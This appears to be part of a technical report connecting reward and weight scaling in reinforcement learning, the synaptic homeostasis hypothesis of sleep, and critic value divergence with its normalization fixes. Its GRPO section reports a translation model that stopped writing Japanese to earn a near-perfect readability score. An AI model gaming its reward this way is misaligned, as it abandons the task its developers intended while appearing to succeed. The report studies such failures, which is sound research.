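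The agent learned to hunt ghosts when trained with PopArt, but gave them no priority over pellets when its rewards were clipped. Clipping changed what the agent pursued because it shrank large rewards more than small ones. In some games, though, the agent scored higher with clipping.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games at once. Without clipping or PopArt, its median score was 0.3% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. It learned nothing on at least half of the games, because the games with large returns dominated the updates. With PopArt, which kept separate statistics for each game, the median was 107%. Multi-game PopArt also gives the critic a separate output for each game, so Hessel and colleagues tested an agent that had these outputs but no rescaling. It did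 slightly worse than the original agent, which suggests that the rescaling made the difference.

The imbalance can also grow during training, because an agent earns larger returns as it gets better at a game, and these give that game still more influence over the shared weights. The training algorithm affects how much this matters. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam already cancelled out many of the differences in scale when an agent had a single value output.

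The researchers varied the rewards, so these experiments do not show that growing weights make one objective dominate. But van Hasselt and colleagues' analysis suggests a connection. Under plain gradient descent, the update to a network's lower layers is proportional to both the prediction error and the final layer's weights. Doubling the targets eventually doubles both, so the lower layers' updates quadruple. By the same formula, if two objectives share lower layers and the final weights for one double, that objective's updates to the shared layers double even if its errors stay the same.

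Developers of language models now face a similar problem when they train with several rewards. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each answer's total reward compares with the group's average. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that rewards have more influence on the result when they vary more. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether, which earned it a near-perfect readability score.

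Their solution was to normalize each reward separately before adding them up, so that multiplying one reward by a positive constant has no effect. A separate language model, used as a judge, rated the trained model's translations better than the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalize each reward separately, but they found that even when rewards are on the same scale, a model may concentrate on a much easier objective whatever weights the developer sets. Withholding the easier reward until the model had met a target on the harder one worked better.

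Normalization can also change priorities by itself. If A and B are the only two answers in a group, and their speed and caution scores are the rewards, normalizing each reward turns the speed scores into +1 and −1 and the caution scores into −1 and +1. Both answers then total 0, and B loses its lead because normalization removes the information that they differed more in caution than in speed.

Researchers disagree about whether that information should count. *DVAO* (2026) deliberately gives more weight to rewards that vary more, on the grounds that they carry a stronger learning signal. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the developer's chosen balance between rewards and changes only the number that divides their total. It gives an example in which one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance that GRPO uses to calculate this divisor.

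Overlapping rewards cause a further problem. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, note that adding two correlated, normalized rewards double-counts whatever they share. They tested a correction on mathematical problems with two nearly identical rewards. It overcompensated, and training reduced the reward they had weighted less, although they had meant the model to pursue both.

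## Does sleep scale synapses back down, and does losing it change what people value?

Animals keep learning throughout their lives, and some sleep researchers think that sleep stops their synapses from growing too strong. If so, a sleep-deprived person is a little like a continually learning agent without weight control, and a change in what that person values could be evidence for the evaluation link. The comparison only works if sleep does weaken synapses, and if the person's preferences change because that weakening is missing rather than because of tiredness or altered brain chemistry.

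### What the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis claims

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli of the University of Wisconsin proposed the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis in 2003. Tononi and Cirelli (2012), in *Time to Be SHY?*, describe sleep as "the price we pay for plasticity". The hypothesis has four parts:

- Waking strengthens synapses overall. Neurons signal important events by firing more, so learning mostly strengthens the connections that carry those signals.
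- Stronger synapses produce larger slow waves in the sleep that follows. Slow waves are swings in brain activity, about one per second, in which large groups of neurons fire and fall silent together.
- Slow waves help to weaken synapses.
- The weakening restores what the day's learning used up, including energy, space, the ability to learn more, and the ability of neurons to tell signals from noise.

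The core claim is that sleep returns synaptic strength to a sustainable level. The two claims about slow waves apply only to animals that have them, such as mammals and birds. Tononi and Cirelli acknowledged in 2012 that the evidence for slow waves weakening synapses was limited and indirect.

Together, the two parts about slow waves describe a control loop similar to weight decay. Strong synapses produce large slow waves, the waves weaken the synapses, and the weaker synapses then produce smaller waves. The weakening stops once the synapses are back at their baseline. Unlike weight decay, this loop runs only during sleep.

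Tononi and Cirelli (2014), in *Sleep and the Price of Plasticity*, explain why the brain would wait until sleep to weaken synapses. Suppose you spend a day with a new acquaintance. Your brain strengthens the synapses that represent this person's face and voice and hardly uses the ones that represent your old friends. If it weakened unused synapses that same day, you would remember the acquaintance and forget your friends. During sleep, spontaneous activity can sample old and new memories more evenly.

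### Even weakening and selective weakening

Whether this process would preserve an animal's preferences depends on which synapses it weakens. Suppose two synapses acted as the speed and caution weights in the earlier coding example, and a day of learning raised them from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.2). The thorough fix would still beat the quick patch, by 1.80 to 1.74. If sleep then weakened both synapses by 18%, the thorough fix would stay ahead, by 1.48 to 1.43. But if sleep left the stronger synapse unchanged and weakened only the other by 18%, to (1.5, 0.98), the quick patch would win by 1.70 to 1.58. Selective weakening can therefore reorder preferences, so sleep could in principle change an animal's values.

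In 2012, Tononi and Cirelli wrote that they had used the word "downscaling" loosely and had never meant that all synapses must shrink by the same factor. By 2014 they favoured what they call down-selection, in which synapses that fire often or fit well with older memories keep their strength, while the rest weaken and may disappear over many nights. The October 2026 review *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* still describes the older idea of a global downscaling that weakens less important connections while preserving the relative differences that learning created.

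In *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)*, Nere, Hashmi and colleagues (2013) simulated how down-selection might work. Their network had six groups of 18 neurons and learned a sequence. During simulated waking, a connection gained 0.1 in strength whenever it took part in a well-matched burst of activity. This strengthened the correct sequence but also some mistakes. During simulated sleep, the neurons fired spontaneously. A connection lost 0.01 each time it fired without a match, but nothing when it took part in a well-matched burst. After several cycles of waking and sleep, only the connections for the correct sequence had any appreciable strength.

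Down-selection depends on competition between synapses. Tononi and Cirelli point out that it would fail in a neuron whose inputs all came from the same source, and they suggest that such neurons might help explain why traumatic memories are so stable.

### Evidence that synapses weaken during sleep

Some of the first direct evidence came from rats. Vyazovskiy, Cirelli and colleagues (2008), in *Molecular and electrophysiological evidence for net synaptic potentiation in wake*, measured a type of AMPA receptor, a protein that lets neurons respond to the chemical messenger glutamate. Levels were 30–40% higher after time awake than after sleep. The frontal cortex's response to an electrical pulse also became steeper while the rats were awake and shallower while they slept. The researchers could easily strengthen the synapses further by stimulating them after sleep, but not after time awake.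 The synapses seemed to be close to their maximum strength after only a few hours awake.

The most detailed anatomical evidence comes from de Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues (2017), who used electron microscopes to measure 6,920 synapses from 12 mice in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle*. Four of the mice had mostly slept for about seven hours, four had been awake by choice, and four had been kept awake with new objects. The area of contact between the two sides of a synapse was about 18% smaller in the mice that had slept than in either waking group. *Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake*, a later review, notes that the number of synapses did not change, so sleep seems to have shrunk them without removing any.

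About 80% of the synapses shrank during sleep in proportion to their size, but the largest 20% did not shrink detectably. This resembles the case in the example where the ranking reversed, although sleep might instead restore an old ranking if it shrank the same synapses that had grown during the day. De Vivo and colleagues could not tell which happened because they measured each mouse only once and did not follow individual synapses through waking and sleep.

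Suppermpool, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish*, followed individual neurons over time by repeatedly imaging all their excitatory synapses, which was possible because zebrafish larvae are transparent. Some types of neuron gained synapses during waking and lost them during sleep. They lost the most after a long period awake and the fewest in the second half of an undisturbed night. Sleep alone was not enough to cause this loss. When the researchers used drugs to put the fish to sleep when they had little need for it, the neurons lost synapses only if the researchers also raised levels of adenosine, a chemical linked to sleep need, and suppressed noradrenaline, a chemical linked to alertness.

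In *Hippocampal ripples down-regulate synapses*, Norimoto, Makino and colleagues (2018) prevented synaptic weakening in mice by silencing ripples, which are brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. After the mice had explored a new place for half an hour, the researchers used light to silence about 98% of their ripples over seven hours of rest, most of it sleep. Synaptic responses gradually weakened in the control mice but not in the mice whose ripples were silenced, although both groups slept for the same length of time. Some control mice received the same light about a tenth of a second too late to stop the ripples.

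The researchers then showed the mice two identical objects and later moved one of them. Control mice spent more time exploring the moved object, but those without ripples treated both objects alike. Norimoto and colleagues think these mice failed to form new memories because their synapses were too strong. In this report's terms, blocking the weakening seems to have caused plasticity loss. The experiment did not test whether the mice's preferences had changed, and it studied weakening in only one brain region.

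### Evidence against the hypothesis

In an early critique, *Erasing Synapses in Sleep*, the neuroscientist Marcos Frank (2012) objected that the hypothesis names no single mechanism, so its supporters can count any sign of weaker synapses after sleep in its favour. He also pointed out that some learning works by weakening synapses, such as learning that a feared signal no longer predicts danger. Sleep can also strengthen synapses. When researchers cover one eye of a kitten and then let it sleep, its visual cortex responds more strongly to the open eye, and the chemical changes match those of synaptic strengthening. Another objection concerns synaptic spines, the small bumps on a neuron where most excitatory synapses form. Young mice lose more spines during sleep than during waking, which is one of the main findings in favour of the hypothesis, but adult mice did not show this difference.

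Tononi and Cirelli replied that their hypothesis is about the function of sleep, which different species may achieve by different mechanisms. They accept that some synapses weaken during waking and others strengthen during sleep. They claim only that net synaptic strength rises during waking and falls during sleep, and say the hypothesis is wrong if it does not. This answers many of Frank's examples, but it means that only measurements of overall strength can test the core claim, and those measurements have given conflicting results.

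In *Sleep promotes branch-specific formation of dendritic spines after learning*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2014) found that sleep helped mice form new spines after learning a movement task. Puentes-Mestril and Aton (2017) report in *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* that the mice lost about half of these new spines when they had to stay awake. In another study they review, five hours of sleep deprivation reduced spine density in part of the mouse hippocampus by about 20%, the opposite of what one would expect if waking simply adds to synapses.

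Puentes-Mestril and Aton also identify weaknesses in the supporting evidence. All the anatomical studies they cover used adolescent animals, whose brains are removing synapses anyway. Many studies compared sleeping and waking animals at different times of day, or kept animals awake with toys that the sleeping ones did not get. They also found a problem with one of the best-known results, for which *Homer1a drives homeostatic scaling-down of excitatory synapses during sleep* (Diering, Nirujogi and colleagues, 2017) is the source. Mouse synapses contained about 20% fewer AMPA receptors in the part of the day when mice usually sleep, and the drop depended on Homer1a, a protein that moves into synapses during sleep. But when Diering's team kept mice awake through that period, receptor levels were the same as in mice that had slept. The daily rhythm, rather than sleep, could therefore explain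 the drop.

Cary and Turrigiano (2021) tested overall synaptic strength directly in *Stability of neocortical synapses across sleep and wake states during the critical period in rats*. They measured the currents at individual synapses in the visual and prefrontal cortex of young rats and found no difference after periods with a lot of sleep or a lot of waking. They also tracked how strongly the visual cortex responded to incoming signals in freely moving rats, and the responses stayed stable through long periods of natural sleep and waking. These results are hard to reconcile with synapses weakening throughout the cortex every night, but synapses could still weaken in particular regions or after unusual amounts of learning.

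Recent work has not settled whether sleep scales synapses back down. Elmenhorst, Foerges and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep deprivation increases levels of the synaptic density marker SV2A*, scanned the brains of 40 people twice. Half slept normally between scans, and the other half had been awake for 28 hours by the second one. The scans measured SV2A, a protein in the packets of chemical messenger on the sending side of a synapse. SV2A rose by about 2–6% in the sleepless group, with statistically significant increases in six of eight brain regions, including the striatum, which helps process rewards. People whose SV2A rose more also had a larger increase in slow waves during a nap afterwards, as the hypothesis predicts.

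A month later, a team with several of the same members reported the opposite change in mice. *Sleep differentially modulates synaptic vesicle protein 2A and spine density* (Ma, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that SV2A had fallen by 13–23%, depending on the region, in adult mice scanned after sleep deprivation. Readings also drifted down in mice that slept normally, so sleep loss may not explain the whole drop. The density of spines, on the receiving side of the synapse, tended to rise after sleep deprivation, but the increase was statistically significant only in one layer of the cortex in adult mice. If the two sides of a synapse can change in opposite directions, it is unclear which one a scan for overall synaptic strength should measure.

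The theory is unsettled too. Kinoshita, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle*, simulated cortical neurons with Hebbian learning rules and found that sleep-like firing strengthened their synapses, while wake-like firing weakened them. Razi and Sancristóbal (2025), in *Heterogeneous synaptic homeostasis*, accept that waking strengthens synapses but argue that uniform strengthening cannot explain why signals spread so much further through the waking brain. They propose that connections between cortical areas strengthen more than those within an area. If they are right, a day awake changes the relative influence of connections, and that kind of growth can reorder preferences.

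The evidence suggests that many synapses become weaker during some kinds of sleep. It doesn't show that this happens throughout the brain or that the weakening preserves the relative strengths of synapses.

### Slow corrections and fast learning

Even if sleep weakens synapses every night, a nightly correction is too slow to stop runaway Hebbian growth by itself. Zenke and Gerstner's simulations implied this, and *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity* (Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli, 2017) makes the same point. If synapses are 18% smaller after sleep, as in the mouse data, they must grow by about 22% during waking to return to their earlier size. A Hebbian synapse that doubled in strength every hour would be about 65,000 times stronger after 16 hours, and an 18% reduction overnight would make almost no difference. Faster checks must already be limiting each day's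 growth to an amount that sleep can reverse.

Staying awake removes only the slow correction, so a sleepless brain is more like an agent whose developer has switched off a periodic correction but left clipping in place. It is a poor model of an agent with no weight control at all. Synapses also have physical limits. If Vyazovskiy and colleagues' rats are typical, a brain kept awake will soon be unable to strengthen its synapses further, while an artificial weight can keep growing for years.

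Not all slow corrections happen during sleep. Neurons in the visual cortex return to their own typical firing rates after a disturbance, and two studies from the same laboratory examined when they do so. Hengen, Torrado Pacheco and colleagues (2016), in *Neuronal firing rate homeostasis is inhibited by sleep and promoted by wake*, lowered firing rates in young rats by closing one eye, and found that the rates recovered only while the rats were awake. Torrado Pacheco, Bottorff and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis*, reopened the eye, which pushed firing rates too high, and found that the rates came down only during sleep. These results are consistent if neurons correct upwards during waking and downwards during sleep. The second study supports a version of the sleep hypothesis in which synapses weaken when neurons have become too active. That version would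 also explain why Cary and Turrigiano saw no change in rats whose vision had not been disturbed.

Homeostasis can also preserve what a neuron responds to while its synapses change. Over days and weeks, the set of neurons that respond to a given place or object gradually changes, which researchers call representational drift. This could disrupt a neuron that relies on their signals, such as one that responds to places where an animal has found food. In *Self-healing codes*, Rule and O'Leary (2022) modelled such a neuron. Homeostasis kept its activity within the usual range, while Hebbian learning strengthened its connections to neurons that had begun to carry the same information. Because many neurons carried overlapping information, the modelled neuron could keep responding correctly without external error feedback.

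The model requires the code to change gradually and contain enough redundancy, and errors can still accumulate. But it shows that large changes in synapses need not change values. It also suggests that homeostasis works best alongside continued learning. Controlling the size of the weights would not be enough if the reading neuron's connections were frozen while its inputs drifted.

### What sleepless people choose

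The clearest evidence that sleep loss changes preferences comes from gambling experiments. In *Sleep deprivation biases the neural mechanisms underlying economic preferences*, Venkatraman, Huettel and colleagues (2011) gave healthy volunteers gambles with several possible gains and losses, and let them improve one outcome. The volunteers tended to reduce their worst losses after a normal night's sleep, but shifted towards increasing their best gains after a night without sleep. Sleep loss also raised activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that responds to value, and lowered it in the anterior insula, which responds to losses.

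A small, uneven change in how heavily a person weighs losses and gains could produce this shift. Suppose a rested person counts each dollar of possible loss as 1.3 and each dollar of possible gain as 1. If the loss and the gain are equally likely, and the person can either reduce the loss or increase the gain by ten dollars, they will reduce the loss. If sleep deprivation changes the weight on losses to 1.1 and the weight on gains to 1.2, they will increase the gain instead. Increasing both weights by the same factor would not change the choice.

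Gujar, Yoo and colleagues (2011) compared sleep-deprived and rested people as they looked at pictures (*Sleep deprivation amplifies reactivity of brain reward networks, biasing the appraisal of positive emotional experiences*). The sleep-deprived group judged more of the pictures to be pleasant, and their reward systems responded more strongly to pleasant ones. Even growth could explain this, since it would push more pictures past a person's threshold for "pleasant" without changing how the person ranks them.

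Other experiments conflict with these results or found no effect. *Sleep deprivation is associated with attenuated parametric valuation and control signals in the midbrain during value-based decision making* (Menz, Büchel and Peters, 2012) found that the brain's value signals weakened after 24 hours awake, and that people chose less consistently between risky options. This is the opposite of sharpening, but it could still fit the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which predicts that neurons distinguish signals from noise less well when too many of their synapses are strong. *Sleep deprivation alters effort discounting but not delay discounting of monetary rewards* (Libedinsky, Massar and colleagues, 2013) reports that sleep-deprived people became less willing to work for money but no less willing to wait for it. A general change in how the brain values rewards would probably have affected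 both.

Staying awake for much longer also disrupts perception and thinking. Waters, Chiu and colleagues (2018), in *Severe sleep deprivation causes hallucinations and a gradual progression toward psychosis with increasing time awake*, reviewed 21 studies with 760 participants. People became anxious and irritable and began to misperceive things after 24 to 48 hours awake. Complex hallucinations and disordered thinking followed, and delusions appeared after about three days. Someone who sees threats that aren't there may act very differently even if their values haven't changed, so these cases are weak evidence that sleep loss changes what people value.

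Most of these effects also seem to be temporary. Normal sleep resolved the psychotic symptoms in many of the cases that Waters and colleagues reviewed, though not in all. Value drift has to last, so a preference that returns to normal after a good night's sleep does not count. The evidence on whether the synaptic changes reverse is incomplete. Elmenhorst and colleagues did not scan their volunteers again after recovery sleep. In Ma and colleagues' mice, SV2A had not rebounded after 24 hours, but the downward drift in the control group makes this hard to interpret.

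Lasting changes are better documented in young animals. Weiss and Donlea (2022), in *Roles for Sleep in Neural and Behavioral Plasticity*, report that a week of disrupted sleep early in life left prairie voles, which normally form close social bonds, less able to form them as adults. Male fruit flies deprived of sleep soon after hatching courted less as adults, but flies deprived later in life did not. These look like lasting changes in what an animal seeks out, but the likely causes are developmental. In the flies, a brain structure that detects social smells had not grown to its normal size, and the voles had changes in inhibitory neurons that mature at that age. Neither result suggests that the animals' synapses had simply grown too strong.

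### Is missing downscaling the cause?

The evidence only partly supports tiredness as an alternative explanation for changed choices. In Venkatraman and colleagues' study, the people whose attention suffered most were not the ones whose preferences shifted most. Elmenhorst and colleagues similarly found no significant correlation between the rise in SV2A and either sleepiness or slower reactions. But they did not test what their volunteers valued, so their study cannot link the synaptic change to a change in preferences.

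Brain chemistry is harder to rule out, because a sleepless night alters many chemical systems at once. Elmenhorst and colleagues list human studies that found increases in receptors for adenosine, serotonin and glutamate. Some of these changes are related to slow waves, so even a correlation between slow waves and choices would not show that synapses were responsible. *Sleep Deprivation in Rats Causes Dissociation of the Synaptic NMDA Receptor* reports that sleep deprivation separates a dopamine receptor from a glutamate receptor it is normally attached to. Dopamine is central to how animals learn from rewards, so changes like this might alter preferences without changing synapse size.

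*Insufficient sleep: Enhanced risk-seeking relates to low local sleep intensity*, by Maric, Montvai and colleagues (2017), comes closest to testing the effects of missed synaptic weakening in people. Participants took more financial risks after a week of shortened nights, without noticing the change. The increase was larger in people who had less slow-wave activity over the right prefrontal cortex during those nights, as expected if sleep had not weakened synapses there as usual. Yet the same people did not take more risks after a single night without sleep, which conflicts with the usual reading of Venkatraman and colleagues' result. Slow-wave activity is also an indirect measure of weakening, which may not occur in every region where slow waves do.

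Diering and colleagues interfered with the weakening more directly. They taught mice to fear a place by shocking them there, then gave some of them a drug that blocks two glutamate receptors involved in the weakening. *Molecular Mechanisms of Memory Consolidation That Operate During Sleep*, a review, reports that mice given the drug during sleep generalised their fear more, while those given it during waking did not. A mouse that generalises fear treats a harmless place as dangerous, so the drug changed how the animals evaluated their surroundings.

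*Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories*, a simulation study published in March 2026, offers a possible explanation. In the simulated network, homeostasis limits the strength of connections between cells that represent a place and amygdala cells that represent whether it is good or bad. The paper suggests that disrupting this homeostasis in animals may make the amygdala overexcitable and so contribute to exaggerated fear. However, the receptors that Diering and colleagues blocked may also help to regulate sleep, so the drug could have worked in another way. And a mouse that cannot tell two places apart may have poor memory rather than changed values.

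Fruit flies use a brain structure called the mushroom body to learn whether a smell predicts something good or bad. Weiss and Donlea report that a night without sleep strengthens the synapses of the cells there that store memories of smells, but not those of the dopamine cells that signal reward or punishment. As in the coding example, this uneven growth could change which option a fly chooses. Sleep deprivation does impair flies' learning, but Weiss and Donlea do not report that it changes which smell flies prefer.

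In the most direct test so far, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023, *Dopamine pathways mediating affective state transitions after sleep loss*) kept mice awake for a short period. The mice became hyperactive and more interested in social contact and sex. They also became less likely to give up on escaping from shocks, a standard measure of depression-like behaviour, and had more dendritic spines in the prefrontal cortex. When the researchers used light to dismantle the recently strengthened synapses there, the mice became more likely to give up again, which suggests that the strengthening had caused their persistence.

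The researchers reversed a change in motivation by undoing growth at particular synapses, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the growth depended on a surge of dopamine, and dopamine released in other brain regions accounted for other changes in behaviour. The mice therefore gained synapses through a specific chemical signal, rather than through a slow build-up of strength after a nightly correction failed. The experiment also did not show that the mice ranked outcomes differently, since an animal may try harder to escape a shock even if it dislikes the shock no more than before.

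## What happens to a reinforcement learner's value estimates without normalization?

Values are easier to study in a reinforcement learning agent with a critic than in a mouse. The critic estimates the value of every action, whereas sleep researchers have to infer a mouse's values from its behaviour. Without activation normalization, the critic's estimates sometimes grow far beyond any reward the agent could earn, and the agent may then change its behaviour even though its reward hasn't changed.

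### How an overestimate feeds itself

A critic estimates an action's return, the total future reward, with later rewards counting for slightly less. It could wait until a task ends and add up the rewards, but most critics use a shortcut called bootstrapping. They move each estimate towards a target made from the reward just received and their own estimate for what comes next:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

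Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, Q(s′, a′) is the critic's estimate for taking action a′ there, and γ is the discount factor, usually just below 1. Suppose the daily assistant earns a reward of 1 for its last step, when its code passes all the tests. If the critic wrongly estimates that step's value at 5 and γ is 0.99, it will learn a value of 4.95 for the step before and 4.90 for the one before that.

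This mistake is harmless if the assistant soon takes the last step and receives 1. It is more serious when the critic overestimates an action that the agent has never tried:

1. The formula uses the highest estimate in the next situation, so the overestimate becomes part of the target for the action that led there.
2. The critic raises its estimate for that earlier action.
3. Both estimates depend on the same weights, so the overestimate rises too.
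4. The next target is higher, and the process repeats.

If the agent tried the overrated action, it would learn how little reward the action brings. But an agent that learns from old recordings, or makes many updates between observations, may repeat this loop thousands of times before it receives any correction.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with a classic example that needs only one weight, w. A critic represents two situations by the numbers 1 and 2, so it values them at w and 2w. The first leads to the second, and there are no rewards, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose w starts at 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the critic updates only its estimate for the first situation. The target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is 0.98 above the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 1.098. But this also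 raises the second situation's value to 2.196, so the target becomes 2.17 and the gap grows to 1.08. Every update multiplies w by 1.098. After ten updates w is about 2.5, and after a hundred it is about 11,500.

If the critic also updated the second situation as often as the agent visited it, w would fall to 0. Divergence here requires bootstrapping, weights shared between situations, and off-policy learning, where the data come from different behaviour than the critic is evaluating. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces the problem to the fact that bootstrapping usually doesn't minimize any fixed objective.

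Many agents combine all three ingredients and still learn well. Van Hasselt's team trained variants of the Atari agent DQN on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, the simplest variant. These estimates often exceeded a million but usually fell back below 100, and they never grew without bound. The most stable variants calculated their targets with a target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) saw divergence in only 0.9% of their experiments.

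### Many updates on little data

Divergence becomes more common when an agent makes many updates for each new observation. Developers may want to do this because observations from real robots or users are expensive. Hussing and colleagues tested an extreme case using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots, on a task in which a finger spins an object. Their agents collected 1,000 random observations and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before collecting any more.

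The critics' estimates started out reasonable and then grew enormously. The more updates an agent had made, the longer it took to start learning afterwards. Most agents could still recover, but they first had to unlearn the inflated values, which took many new observations.

Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting to early data and recommended periodic resets. But a critic that has merely overfitted should be accurate on the data it trained on, and these critics badly overestimated those 1,000 observations too. Hussing and colleagues therefore looked for another cause:

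- **Unfamiliar actions.** When they penalized the agent for choosing actions unlike the recorded ones, the estimates grew much less, though still too much.
- **The training algorithm.** Adam combines momentum with a running average of squared gradients, which it uses to set the size of its steps. Gradient descent with ordinary momentum almost eliminated the divergence, whereas RMSProp, which keeps only the average of squares, made it worse. This suggests that the squared term was responsible, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary.
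- **Statistical bias.** The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. The estimates diverged anyway.

Weight decay reduced the divergence but didn't prevent it, and agents trained with it never earned very high returns. Hussing and colleagues point out that decay shrinks all weights, even when the data support high value estimates.

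Their own remedy was a form of activation normalization. A critic's last layer multiplies a list of features φ by weights w. They divided the features by their own length first, which places them on a unit ball:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)/‖φ(s, a)‖.

When feature vectors are scaled to length 1, the value estimate cannot exceed ‖w‖ for any action, however unfamiliar. Suppose w is (1, 1), a familiar action has features (3, 4) and an unfamiliar one has (300, 400). Without normalization, the critic's estimates are 7 and 700. With normalization, both feature vectors become (0.6, 0.8), and both estimates are 1.4. In the earlier one-weight example, both situations would have the feature 1, and each update would multiply w by 0.999 instead of 1.098.

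After 100,000 updates on the same 1,000 observations, an agent with normalized features began learning immediately, and its value estimates were about the right size. The method doesn't limit the final layer's weights, w, so they can still grow. The earlier layers ended up with smaller weights than in the unnormalized critic, and the last layer did most of the scaling.

Hussing and colleagues also found divergence in normal training. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run, the value estimates of agents making 32 updates per observation diverged at unpredictable times, including late in training. They then compared agents on 15 control tasks. Normalized agents did much better than ordinary ones at both 8 and 32 updates per observation. With 8 updates, they had about the same average return as ordinary agents that made 32 updates and were reset periodically. The largest difference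 was on tasks with a simulated dog, which has many joints to control. Ordinary agents with resets did no better than random on these tasks, while normalized agents performed well with a single update per observation.

The agents had problems besides divergence. Normalized agents did slightly worse with 32 updates than with 8. Resetting only the policy recovered much of the lost performance, which suggests that some of the damage was outside the critic.

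### Why extreme actions gain the most

Offline learning, in which an agent has a fixed dataset and can never test its estimates, is the worst case for this loop. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, worked out when it diverges. Let G(x, x) measure how much an update to a recorded action x changes the estimate for x itself, and let G(x*, x) measure how much it changes the estimate for x*, the action that the critic rates highest in the next situation. For a single example, the estimates diverge if

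γG(x*, x) > G(x, x).

The target then moves away faster than the estimate approaches it, which Yue and colleagues call self-excitation. In the one-weight example, G(x, x) is 1 and G(x*, x) is 2, so the estimate diverges for any γ above one half.

Ordinary networks are prone to this because their outputs are almost linear far from the training data, so a small change in slope near the data produces a large change in output far away. In a two-layer network, Yue and colleagues found that an update near the centre of the input range changed the output at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. The value estimates for extreme actions, such as pushing a robot's joint as hard as possible, therefore rise the most with each update. When estimates diverged, the agents' preferred actions moved to the edge of the allowed range and stayed there.

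Yue and colleagues also predicted how fast the weights would grow. In ordinary training with Adam, the norm grows roughly as the square root of time, but in a diverging critic the steps all point the same way and the norm grows in proportion to time. After 10,000 steps, the group of 100 weights from the earlier example would reach a norm of about 100, compared with 1.41 in ordinary training. The value estimates grow faster than the weights, as time to the power of the number of layers. Yue and colleagues tested three-layer critics, and the estimates grew cubically.

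Layer normalization stopped the divergence. It made an update's influence strongest near the action being updated and weaker further away. Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made little difference. Layer normalization helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the usual data, it raised one algorithm's total score on nine tasks from 50 to 300, but with all the data it hardly mattered.

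Yue and colleagues' theory does not cover agents that keep collecting data, because new observations keep changing how the value estimates influence each other. They also tested SAC on two tasks with new data coming in. SAC without a slowly updated target network scored close to zero, but adding layer normalization made it perform as well as the standard version.

### What layer normalization can guarantee

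Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) prove in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that bootstrapping can be stable even with off-policy data. They call a critic stable if its average update always moves the weights closer to a fixed point, where the average update is zero. Off-policy data can prevent this, as in the one-weight example, and so can a network's curvature, meaning that the effect of changing a weight depends on the weights' current values.

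Layer normalization makes the curvature problem vanish as the network gets wider. It also caps the off-policy problem, however large the weights before the normalization are. The remaining off-policy problem comes from the final layer, and a penalty on that layer's weights can remove it. The penalty must be slightly stronger than (γL/2)², where L is the steepest slope of the activation function after the normalization. This threshold is about 0.25 when γ = 0.99 and L = 1. The proof also requires a very small penalty on the earlier weights.

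In a test problem designed to make bootstrapping diverge, layer normalization provided most of the stability and the penalty added only a little. Layer normalization alone was enough in all of Gallici and colleagues' other environments. They advise using the penalty sparingly, because a strong one pulls the value estimates towards zero.

The guarantee assumes that the weights stay within a fixed region and that the learning rate shrinks towards zero, conditions that a continually learning agent may not meet. Gallici and colleagues also note that a critic can settle at a fixed point and still estimate the true values incorrectly. A stable critic could therefore rank actions in the wrong order.

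### Normalized critics at larger scale

Recent work mostly confirms that large critics need normalization. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained critics eight times as wide as usual. They counted a critic as diverged if its loss passed 100 million or its average estimate passed a million. On a simulated walking task with four updates per observation, 17 of 32 unnormalized critics diverged within 80,000 steps, while none of the 32 with layer normalization did. With 16 updates per observation, all ten wide unnormalized critics diverged, but none of 24 critics of standard size did.

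In the 15 pairs of runs where neither critic diverged, however, the normalized agents had a median return of 85, compared with 252 for the unnormalized agents. The runs lasted only 80,000 steps, so the normalized agents might have caught up later. Bu and colleagues also found that how quickly value estimates grew in the first 15,000 steps helped predict which critics would diverge, so developers could monitor this growth early in training.

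Inactive units, which researchers often treat as a sign of plasticity loss, also appeared without inflated values. On a different task, more than three quarters of the units in some critics had become inactive, but these critics kept learning and their value estimates stayed in the hundreds.

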